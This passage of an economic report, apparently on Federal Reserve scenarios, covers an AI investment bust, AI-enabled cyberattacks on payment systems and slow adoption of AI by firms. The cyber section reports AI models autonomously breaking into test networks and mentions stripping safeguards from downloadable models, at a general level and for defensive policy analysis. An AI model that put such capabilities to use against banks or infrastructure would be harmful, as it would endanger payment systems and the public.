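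Banks look fairly well protected. EconoTimes reports that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion in exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private lenders, utilities and others involved in the financing, but these include some of the safest borrowers in the country, and banks reportedly have nearly as much capital as they have ever had. Hedge funds are a bigger worry because they are borrowing more relative to their own money than at any time since the Fed's data began in 2013. When prices fall, a fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell whatever it can, which spreads the fall to assets unconnected with AI.

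The Bank of England's main concern is this kind of spread. On 26 November it warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one market was increasingly likely to reach others. It also reported that since July investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, and that the spillovers between markets had so far been limited. It is mildly reassuring that several moderate falls didn't cause a crisis, but they are weak evidence of what a large fall would do.

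In the survey published with the Fed's report, 87 percent of respondents named AI as a prominent risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. The 87 percent figure overstates the fear of disappointing profits because it includes people worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. However, the Fed collected the answers in September and October, before technology shares fell in November.

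### A worked example

Estimates of the wealth effect usually fall between 2 and 5 cents of spending a year for each dollar of share wealth. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated 3.2 cents by comparing US counties with different amounts of share wealth. The table uses 3 cents and assumes that households own $60 trillion in shares, including those in funds and retirement accounts, and that annual GDP is $33 trillion. The $60 trillion is a round number for illustration, and the results rise or fall in proportion to it.

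The estimate of lost investment uses Furman's figures. Data center spending is 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that the United States imports three-quarters of what this extra money buys, so a return to the trend would cost American producers about 0.3 percent of GDP.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Spending lost in a year | As a share of GDP | With lost AI investment |
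|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 20% | $12 trillion | $360 billion | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 40% | $24 trillion | $720 billion | 2.2% | 2.5% |

In Furman's results, each 1 percent fall in GDP goes with a rise of about half a point in the unemployment rate. A 20 percent fall in share prices would therefore raise the unemployment rate by about 0.7 points. A 40 percent fall would raise it by about 1.3 points, from 4.3 percent to 5.6 percent.

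The example leaves out several things that matter. Households adjust their spending over a year or two, and some of what they stop buying is imported, which makes the loss smaller. Tighter credit and spending cuts by people who lose their jobs make it larger. The Fed would also cut interest rates.

### What published models show

Furman used FRB/US, the Fed staff's model, to estimate what the boom has added to the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, the data centers alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the rise in AI share prices brought the gain to about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. In the simulation, people form expectations from past patterns, and the Fed moves interest rates gradually in response to inflation and the output gap.

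A bust in this model roughly reverses the boom, but faster. Furman finds that it would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, which he calls "nothing resembling a recession". Other estimates are based on different assumptions about what goes wrong.

| Estimate | What goes wrong | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, November 2026 | The data center boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
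| International Monetary Fund (IMF), January 2026 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | World growth about 0.4 points lower |
| Gita Gopinath, formerly of the IMF, October 2025 | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com bust | US growth about 2 points lower, before counting lost investment |

Most of the difference between Furman and Gopinath probably comes from the size of the fall in share prices each assumes. In Furman's version, lower interest rates also limit the damage and could revive parts of the economy that have struggled during the boom. Private investment outside data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and spending on offices, factories and warehouses has dropped sharply.

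Furman calls the simulation "just one model, not the definitive truth". Its symmetry is one reason to think the result is too mild. Lenders lose money when a borrower fails, but rising prices don't give them a matching windfall, as the example of the campus shows. The staff's own record is another reason. Their November 1999 scenario of a 20 percent fall in share prices did not include a recession. At the end of 2001 the S&P 500 was a little less than 20 percent below its level when they wrote the scenario, and the country had just been through a recession. The staff had left out the collapse in business investment, and nobody could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September.

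In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter find that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the companies' planned spending. They assume a 50 percent chance of such a jump in each of two years, which leaves a 25 percent chance that it happens in neither. Without a matching rise in expected profits, they write, the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy. That would be far worse than anything in Furman's simulation, where no company fails. But the firms can slow their spending long before that point, and most have large businesses besides AI.

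### The dot-com bust

The closest precedent is the collapse of internet and telecom shares that began in March 2000. By October 2002 the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, had lost 78 percent of its value and the broader S&P 500 had lost 49 percent. Business investment fell in 2001 and 2002. Telecom companies had laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed, and several of the largest, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt.

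The recession lasted only from March to November 2001, and GDP fell by less than 1 percent. But unemployment rose from 4.3 percent at the start of the recession to 6.3 percent in June 2003, long after output had begun to recover. The Fed cut the policy rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent during 2001, and a housing boom supported spending.

Shareholders lost heavily on internet stocks in the dot-com crash, but productivity still grew by about 3 percent a year or more from 2001 to 2004, an important difference from Warsh's scenario. Firms were learning to use the computers and networks they had bought in the 1990s.

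A bust in AI might leave less behind than the telecom bust did. Unused fiber later carried cheap traffic for decades, whereas AI chips lose value within a few years. The buildings and power lines would last, but they account for only about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. If investment stopped for several years, firms that wanted to use AI in 2030 would have a lot of old hardware. They would also have the trained models and what people had learned from using them, which don't wear out in the same way.

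Today's borrowers are stronger than the telecom companies of the 1990s, many of which had little profit and paid for their networks with debt. Hyperscalers covered most of their investment from their own cash until 2026. Some AI spending also goes to imports, so American producers would bear only part of a cut. But US shares were worth about 1.4 times annual GDP in early 2000 and more than twice GDP in late 2025, so the same percentage fall in share prices would now reduce household spending more.

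Circular financing also has a precedent in Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, which promised customers billions of dollars in loans to buy its products. When the customers failed, Lucent lost both the sales and the loans, and laid off tens of thousands of workers.

### Are the share prices justified?

The seven companies most involved in the AI buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to Furman, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Profits have also grown. Fan reports that the price of S&P 500 shares relative to expected earnings fell over the past year because earnings forecasts rose faster than prices. This ratio usually climbs in a bubble. Cisco, the star of the internet boom, traded at more than 100 times expected earnings in March 2000.

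Customers are also paying for AI. Carollo and colleagues find that the firms that produce AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the Richmond Fed's magazine that AI was creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains" (Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*).

A price can be reasonable even if it later collapses. Suppose a company will be worth $500 billion if AI transforms the economy and $50 billion if it doesn't, and each outcome is equally likely. A fair price today is about $275 billion, yet investors who pay it have a 50 percent chance of losing more than 80 percent of their money.

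This case is vulnerable because it depends on forecasts. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes the earnings expectations behind current valuations as "very ambitious" and warns that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. If a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the designer's chips, the designer reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

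Ordinary accounting also makes profits look higher during a boom. When a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips, the seller immediately reports the full amount as revenue, while the buyer might spread the cost over five years and report only $20 billion in the first. Their combined profits therefore look strongest while investment is rising. If investment stops, the seller loses that revenue and the buyer still has four years of costs to report. Today's price-to-earnings ratio is more reassuring than Cisco's was, but much of those earnings would disappear if investment slumped.

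### Signs that a slowdown has begun

A fall in share prices alone would not be enough evidence that this scenario was unfolding. *AI발 금융위험 경고한 미연준, 17일 엔비디아 첫 시험대* (이, 2026) reports that AI and other large technology shares dropped sharply in mid-November after Jensen Huang left as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. The loss of one executive can lower a company's value without changing what AI is worth to its users. The scenario would look more likely if analysts also cut their earnings forecasts for several years ahead and hyperscalers announced smaller investment budgets.

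Soto and colleagues recommend following three measures of investment: the companies' own reports, the Census Bureau's monthly figures on data center construction, and quarterly national spending on computers. They write that a marked slowdown could mean that companies expect lower returns, but it could also mean that they have built enough or can't get financing. A hyperscaler that rents a data center instead of building one will report less investment even though the building still goes up, so a fall in both construction and computer spending would be better evidence of a slowdown than a fall in reported investment.

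The bond market would show whether lenders were becoming nervous. According to 樊, the extra interest that companies pay compared with the government had barely changed by November for those with good credit ratings and had risen slightly for riskier ones. Some funds that lend to private companies were already limiting how much money investors could withdraw. A widening gap between the interest rates paid by data center developers and by other borrowers with the same credit rating would suggest that lenders were worried about AI in particular.

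Growth in consumer spending would weaken first among high earners, who own most of the shares. Layoffs would follow in construction, equipment manufacturing and the businesses that serve wealthy customers. Unemployment would rise, as in the displacement scenario, but GDP growth would weaken instead of staying fast.

The lack of productivity gains would take much longer to confirm. Output per hour often falls early in a slump because sales drop before firms cut staff, and then jumps when sales recover. Economists would have to wait until unemployment was back near its old level to see whether productivity was growing at 1.5 percent a year or closer to 3.

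## An AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure

On 16 November, Warsh separately raised the danger that criminals or a hostile government could use AI to break into the computers behind payments, banking, electricity or communications. The staff apparently did not model this danger. It comes from AI that works very well, unlike a slump after disappointed investment, which would start because AI did less than investors had paid for.

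### What the Fed runs and what it relies on

The Fed operates some of this infrastructure itself. Its largest payment system, Fedwire, moves money between banks by changing their reserves, the balances they hold at the Fed. Fedwire handled more than 700,000 transfers a day in 2020, worth over $3 trillion, according to Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee's *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025). At that pace, it handles payments equal to a year's GDP in about seven working days. The Fed also runs FedNow, a newer system for instant payments. At his confirmation hearing in April, Warsh said all the payment systems needed "substantial reform" and that some people called FedNow "FedYesterday", according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026).

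Banks depend on infrastructure that other organizations own. They reach Fedwire over telecom networks, their data centers need electricity, and many of them rent software from the same suppliers. The Fed supervises many banks but has no authority over how a power company protects its grid.

A disruption can also start at the Fed. In February 2021 an operational error, not an attack, interrupted Fedwire and several other Fed services for hours, and banks across the country had to wait.

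### From the Mythos meeting to the November speech

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then Fed chairman, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. The meeting was about Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted to be sure banks knew the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

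OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* lists the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those at the meeting. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. The bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting, so gathering them took less effort than the word "urgent" suggests. Most details come from unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television.

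Two weeks later, at the confirmation hearing, Senator Pete Ricketts asked Warsh how he would modernize the Fed's risk assessments and scenario exercises to prepare for models like Mythos. Warsh answered, without giving specifics, that AI brought "real risks and real challenges" and that the central bank needed to be "on the front end of it".

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said more in a speech on 27 April, which the Fed published on 1 May. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) argued that a bank can use a model like Mythos to find and repair its own weaknesses, while an attacker can use it to find and exploit them. Banks of all sizes had told regulators they were worried about getting access to Mythos. Bowman promised to keep refining the Fed's approach to cybersecurity but announced no new requirements.

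Bowman also said that the Fed and two other regulators had just clarified that their guidance on the risks of banks' models does not cover generative AI or AI agents. That guidance was about the models banks use for tasks such as judging borrowers, and had little to do with keeping intruders out.

Warsh was blunter in July than in his brief remark in November. On 14 July, he told a House committee about AI's potential effects on the economy (Warsh, 2026, *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*). The next day, he said that his most immediate concern was a cyberattack by a foreign country or terrorist group (Roland, 2026, *US Fed's Warsh says most instant concern is cyber attack*). CFO Dive reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee he had spent his first seven weeks making sure that banks "and the Fed itself" knew their vulnerabilities to attacks using AI. He added, "I still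 think we've got some work to do on that."

### How good AI has become at hacking

The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models on simulated computer networks. In the spring it found that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

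By December the AI Security Institute had a much harder test. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network with no deliberate way in, whose design security experts had reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. The institute's chief executive said they had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

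The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public version, a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A large bank has a security team on duty day and night, and breaking into its network would not by itself stop its payments for a day. The low cost is still worrying, because many more groups could try an attack if it costs a few hundred dollars instead of requiring weeks of work by skilled people.

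Safeguards help only while companies that enforce them control the strongest models. Anyone can run a freely downloadable model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. In 2025 such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap, although it warned that its estimate might not hold for the jump in ability that came with Mythos. Banks should probably plan on having only months before attackers have models like those of December 2026.

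### How one bank's outage spreads

Banks pay each other huge sums every day and count on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Suppose there are three banks, each with $2 billion in reserves. On a normal day, bank A pays B $10 billion in installments, B pays C $10 billion, and C pays A $10 billion. The same money goes round several times, and each bank ends the day with the $2 billion it started with.

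Now an attack leaves A able to receive payments but not send them. B can pay C only the $2 billion it already has. C then has $4 billion and pays all of it to A. Because A can't send any money out, it ends the day with all $6 billion of reserves in the system.

| Payments made ($ billion) | A to B | B to C | C to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| A cannot send | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
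| A cannot send, and B and C wait to be paid first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cannot send, and the Fed lends B $8 billion | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Of the $24 billion in missing payments in the second row, A owed only $10 billion. The other $14 billion failed because B and C ran out of cash. In the third row, each bank protects itself by holding on to its reserves, which economists call liquidity hoarding, and payments stop altogether. A loan from the Fed would let B and C make all their payments, but A's would still be missing because only A can send them.

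The trouble reaches the rest of the economy when A's customers can't pay their suppliers or staff. A company with plenty of money in its account could miss payroll. If rumors spread that other banks are affected, people may also withdraw money from banks that are working normally.

### The New York Fed's "pre-mortem"

In a pre-mortem, planners assume a disaster has already happened and work out how it unfolded. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, did this with records of Fedwire payments from 2018. For each day, they removed the payments sent by one of the five most active banks, kept the rest, and recalculated every other bank's end-of-day reserves. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell far enough below its recent average.

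On average, the loss of one big bank's payments impaired only 6 percent of other institutions. But these included some very large banks, and they held 38 percent of the assets of all banks not attacked. The five most active banks send about half of all payments by value, mostly to other big banks.

The figure depends on modeling choices. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), puts the average at 31 percent. The table shows how other assumptions changed the results.

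| What happens | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The outage lasts five days instead of one | Other banks' shortfall of cash grows from $122 billion to about $1 trillion |
| A supplier that serves several large and medium-sized banks fails, and all its clients with it | Impairs banks with about 60 percent of assets |
| A large bank goes down during market turmoil, as in late February and early March 2020 | About 50 percent more damage than in the rest of 2020 |

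Eisenbach and colleagues also estimated that when banks hoard, the forgone payments can exceed 2.5 times a day's GDP. That would be only roughly 5 percent of the normal Fedwire total, since US GDP in 2018 was about $56 billion a day and Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day. Comparing the forgone payments with GDP makes the loss look larger than it is, because most Fedwire payments settle financial trades and don't pay for newly produced goods and services. Hoarding also increased the impaired share of the network by only about 1 percent.

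On 9 percent of the days in the data, the failure of a group of small US banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, would have impaired at least one of the largest institutions. These small banks are the least likely to have had early access to a model like Mythos.

An "impaired" bank has unusually low reserves but isn't necessarily bankrupt, because it can normally borrow for a day or two. The economists had to guess the point at which a shortage becomes serious. They assumed that other banks keep making payments as usual, which makes the main estimate milder than it might be. They also assumed that the attack succeeds, so the results don't measure how likely a successful attack is.

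The damage from an attack depends partly on the amount of reserves in the system. In their 2025 article, Eisenbach and colleagues found that the estimated damage began to fall in the second week of March 2020, when the Fed was adding large amounts of cash to the markets. If Warsh's task force on balance sheet policy led the Fed to shrink its holdings substantially, banks would have fewer reserves to draw on during an attack.

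### What happened in a real attack

As of January 2025, no cyberattack had caused a crisis across the US financial system. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) examines a smaller attack, which forced a supplier of banking technology offline for several days. The supplier's client banks had trouble sending payments, and banks with no connection to the supplier then received less than they expected.

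The damage did not spread further. Contingency plans at the banks and the supplier cut the effect on payments by more than half, and large banks coped better than small ones. An earlier version of the study, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), notes that the Fed gave the supplier's clients extra time to submit payments. Kotidis and Schreft found that banks short of incoming money used their reserves if they had enough. Otherwise, smaller banks borrowed from the Fed and larger ones borrowed from other banks.

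This is good evidence that the Fed's tools work when an attack hits one supplier and most banks are healthy, but much weaker evidence that they would work if an attack hit a top-five bank or several suppliers at once. If AI makes attacks cheaper, several at once may become more likely.

### What the Fed can do, and what it must leave to others

The Fed's first tool is lending. Banks can borrow against collateral at its discount window, and the Fed can supply cash to the market as a whole by buying securities. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* describes how the Fed supplied reserves when payments stalled after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Damage to communications in lower Manhattan had left some banks receiving money they could not pass on. Discount window loans rose to about $45 billion the day after the attacks, from well under $1 billion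 on an ordinary day.

The Fed can also keep Fedwire open later, which has few drawbacks and gives a bank that has the money more time to get its systems working or switch to a backup. A loan is of little use to a bank that can't send payments.

An attack that corrupts a bank's records is harder to deal with. If the bank doesn't know how much its customers have, it has to rebuild its accounts before it can safely pay anyone. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might then need to declare a bank holiday, a temporary closure that gives technicians time to recover the data. They could also suspend rules on how much cash banks must hold, or publicly certify which banks are unaffected. Another proposal is for the government to provide backup facilities in the most important markets, because each bank would pay the full cost of its own backup while other banks got much of the benefit.

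Most of the preparation has to happen before an attack. Fed supervisors examine how banks manage their technology and suppliers, and banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. The Fed also takes part in exercises in which banks and agencies rehearse an attack. These can expose basic problems, such as a contact list that no one can open when the network is down.

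Other agencies have to handle much of the defense and response. The Treasury leads on protecting the financial sector, the Department of Energy does the same for power, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates across industries. The FBI investigates the attackers. If a power cut stops payments, the Fed can lend to banks, but it can't restore power.

With several agencies involved, firms also face several sets of rules. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) summarizes the roundtable at which Bowman spoke in April. Firms there asked for more consistent incident-reporting requirements and for an approach that doesn't punish those who report promptly. Some complained that suppliers may start using AI tools without telling the banks they serve. Banks also said they had little control over their suppliers' own suppliers.

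### Why a model of the economy is the wrong tool

FRB/US, the staff's usual model, runs in quarterly steps and contains no payment system. Suppose an attack cuts national output by 10 percent for three working days, and output then returns to normal. A quarter has about 64 working days, so output for the quarter falls by about 0.5 percent, or by close to zero if people make up the lost work and shopping within the quarter. The model would show a small dip or nothing, even though millions of people might have been unable to pay for anything for three days.

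Such models also describe disturbances that nobody plans. An attacker, unlike a drought, can wait for a bad week in the markets. Past attacks are a poor guide to the odds because attackers' abilities have changed so much within a year. In *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Baker and Lee (2026) use data on thousands of financial and technology firms to build an index of how vulnerable the financial system is. Supervisors can use such an index to decide where to look, but it does not provide a path for GDP.

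Economists can still work out the consequences of an attack if they assume its size. Rogers, Colyar and Zandi (2024), in *Cyberattack Contagion in the Financial System*, considered two hypothetical attacks on US finance. This approach is most useful for long disruptions. If a region lost power for a month, output and income would fall enough to matter for the quarter, and the FOMC might have to consider changing interest rates.

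In the first days, though, a lower policy rate would not restore a bank's computer systems. The important questions then would be which payments go first, how long a bank can operate from its backups, and who has authority to keep Fedwire open. Officials can settle these questions in advance without knowing whether the chance of an attack is 1 percent or 20 percent.

### The same tools help defenders

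Banks with access to the AI model Mythos have used it to find unknown flaws before attackers do, and larger banks have shared findings that serve as warnings to smaller ones, according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026). Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank said that lack of access was "no excuse for doing nothing".

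Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code and systems, which outsiders usually can't see in full, and Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos before attackers could get anything similar. But an attacker may need only one of the many flaws that a bank has to find and repair. Repairing a flaw also takes longer than finding it. Before a bank replaces a decades-old system that processes payroll, it has to test the change, because a faulty repair could itself cause an outage.

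AI could therefore make banks safer in the long run but leave them more exposed for the next year or two. The outcome depends a good deal on how fast they can make repairs, and small banks with old systems and few engineers are likely to be slowest.

### What the public knows about the Fed's plans

Neither Warsh nor Bowman has publicly explained what the Fed would do in an AI-enabled attack. The Board's annual cybersecurity reports to Congress describe its policies and supervision in general terms. On 17 April, ten days after the Mythos meeting, the New York Fed co-hosted an annual cybersecurity conference at Columbia University. The New York Fed's *Navigating the Complex Landscape of Cyber Risk to Financial Stability* (2026) emphasizes measurement, on the principle that nobody can manage a risk they can't measure.

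Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed plan would also help an attacker, but the Fed could disclose more at little risk. It could say whether its exercises have covered an outage of several days at one of the five largest banks, and whether small banks now get warnings about newly found flaws as quickly as large ones do. Warsh told senators in July that there was still work to do, and he did not report in November how much of it the Fed had finished.

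## Slow adoption by firms

The old systems and slow testing that delay a bank's security repairs also delay its use of AI for everything else. Central Banking reported that economists at the San Francisco conference told Warsh that the pace of adoption depends more on firms than on the technology, and that use of AI is "wide but shallow". None of the staff's three scenarios quite covers an outcome in which AI works well and its customers benefit, but growth stays near its long-run average for years because most firms are slow to reorganize around it.

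The San Francisco Fed agenda had four sessions after Warsh's speech.

| Session | Moderator | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| The pace and scope of adoption | Warsh | Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks), Patrick Collison (Stripe), Max Levchin (Affirm) |
| How AI will reshape the economy | Warsh | Nick Bloom (Stanford), Dan Huttenlocher (MIT), Jonathan Levin (president of Stanford), Cecilia Rouse (Brookings) |
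| What happens when businesses adopt AI | Mary Daly | Svenja Gudell (Indeed), Jim Liefer (Ambi Robotics), Michael Senske (Pearson Packaging Systems), Erik Wexler (Providence) |
| Where to go from here | Warsh | Marc Andreessen, Gina Raimondo (former commerce secretary) |

Central Banking's headline attributes the view to "economists" without naming them. Bloom had argued much the same in March, so he at least holds it, but it is unclear how far Levin, Rouse or Huttenlocher agree.

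### Electric motors and the J-curve

In *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Bloom (2026) compared AI with the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories were tall and narrow because belts connected the machines to one long shaft turned by the engine. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a single electric motor and kept the shaft, which did little for output. The large gains came after they gave machines their own small motors and moved into sprawling single-story buildings. Bloom put the delay at 20 to 30 years.

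The economic historian Paul David drew the same comparison for computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and more than half by about 1920. David was responding to Robert Solow's 1987 remark, quoted in Money and Banking: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

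Many offices now use AI the way those early factories used the single motor. A bank analyst might need two days to write up a loan application. AI can do it in an hour, but if the credit committee still meets only on Thursdays, most customers will wait just as long for an answer. The bank has to change how it approves loans to gain much from AI.

The time firms spend reorganizing also produces the productivity J-curve, in which measured gains come late. A firm with 100 employees might produce $20 million of output a year. If five of them spend two years redesigning the firm's work instead of serving customers, annual output falls to $19 million. In the third year they return to their old jobs, everyone is 10 percent more productive than at the start, and output rises to $22 million. Measured productivity falls 5 percent in the first year, stays flat in the second, and rises about 16 percent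 in the third.

The delay is longer for a whole economy because firms start at different times. In the table, all firms are like this one, and a tenth of them begin reorganizing each year.

| Year | Firms reorganizing | Firms that have finished | National productivity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | −0.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | −1.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | +2% |
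| 10 | 20% | 80% | +7% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% | +10% |

In this example, AI succeeds at every firm, but after three years the national figure is back at its starting level. Investors who paid for chips that last five years might give up before most of the gains arrived, so slow adoption could itself cause the slump in Warsh's third scenario.

AI may well spread faster than electricity did. Firms don't have to build new factories, and most rent AI from outside providers. Employees are often familiar with it already, because more people use it outside their jobs than in them, which is unusual for a new technology. The San Francisco Fed (2026) also credits the accessible, humanlike interface of ChatGPT and its rivals with getting people to try them. Bloom repeated a technology entrepreneur's estimate that cloud computing took ten years to reach about half of firms, while AI reached three-quarters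 in three years. But both figures measure how soon firms start using a technology, and the electric motor's delay came after firms had started using it.

### What holds firms back

Bloom gave an example from his job running admissions to Stanford's economics PhD program. About 700 people apply, with thousands of letters, and transcripts in many languages. AI would be well suited to comparing them, but Stanford doesn't allow it because it doesn't want news stories saying it uses AI to choose its students. Other organizations have security rules about moving data in and out. Bloom expects obstacles like these to matter more than the technology over the next two or three years, and most of them to be gone within ten years.

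Firms' data are often poorly organized too. An insurer that keeps claims in one old program and customer records in another has to connect them before an AI agent can settle a claim. Arora warned the conference of a coming "technology rebuild", according to Stan. Staff also have to learn which results they can trust, and what works at one company may not work at another. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, concluded in a report on another event there that companies would need to experiment to find what suited their business.

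Legal risk can make it sensible for firms to delay adopting AI. Suppose AI saves a firm $50 on each contract it reviews, but misses a clause in one contract out of 1,000, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss is $100 per contract, twice the saving. The firm could pay a lawyer $40 to check each contract, which would leave $10 of the saving if the lawyer caught every mistake. If a better model missed a clause in one contract out of 10,000, the expected loss would drop to $10, and the firm would save $40 per contract without the lawyer.

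The pace of adoption depends on the technology as well as on firms, because better technology removes some of firms' reasons for caution. Still, evidence from the past year favors the economists' view that firms are the main constraint. AI models improved enormously between late 2025 and October 2026, but the share of businesses using them rose steadily, without a jump.

### How many firms use AI?

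The largest survey, run by the Census Bureau, goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, so each of the 1.2 million in the sample answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". The bureau then widened it to "any of its business functions", and the measured share rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. Charts that ignore the new wording make this rise look like a surge in AI use.

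Other surveys give very different answers.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 25% |
| Ramp, a payments company | Its business customers that pay for AI | September 2026 | More than 50% |
| Bloom and co-authors | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
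| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Census Bureau, extra questions | Businesses whose workers use AI in work-related tasks | November 2025–January 2026 | 23% |

The Ramp figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), and the figure for workers comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The share of businesses whose workers use AI in their tasks comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes extra questions in the Census Bureau's survey.

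Much of the gap comes from who answers. Bloom, who has worked with the Census Bureau for more than 20 years, says the people who fill in its forms tend to be fairly junior and may not know what the rest of the company does. Ramp looks for regular payments to well-known AI companies, which misses some uses, but its customers are mostly young, technology-minded firms. The Census figure also gives a café the same weight as a bank. Bonney and colleagues found that the 18 percent of firms that used AI last winter had 32 percent of employees.

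Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They recruited executives by telephone, with help from central banks, because AI bots are now common in paid online surveys of executives. About 30 percent of those they approached agreed to take part. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which is another reason its figure is so much higher than the Census Bureau's.

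The Census figure is probably too low, but it is useful for following the trend. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows it rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. At that pace, half of businesses would be using AI around the end of 2029. According to Willison, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

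### From any use to higher output

A firm counts as a user even if its only use of AI is one employee asking a chatbot to edit an advertisement. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, not to take tasks over. Scribner's *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (2026) reports similar habits among 2,474 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training program. About 64 percent used AI to write marketing material, but only 15 percent used it for coding. The senior executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

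Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *AI, Productivity, and Work*. They surveyed 734 senior financial executives at US companies, according to a summary by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. In the *AI Survey Appendix*, median revenue is $46 million and median planned spending on AI in 2026 is $35,000. A firm with both figures would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue on AI. Mean planned spending is $8.3 million because a few very large firms plan to spend far more.

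Large companies are starting to use AI more widely. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40 percent of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI. Even so, organizations are still trying to capture more of the benefits that their employees get from using AI individually.

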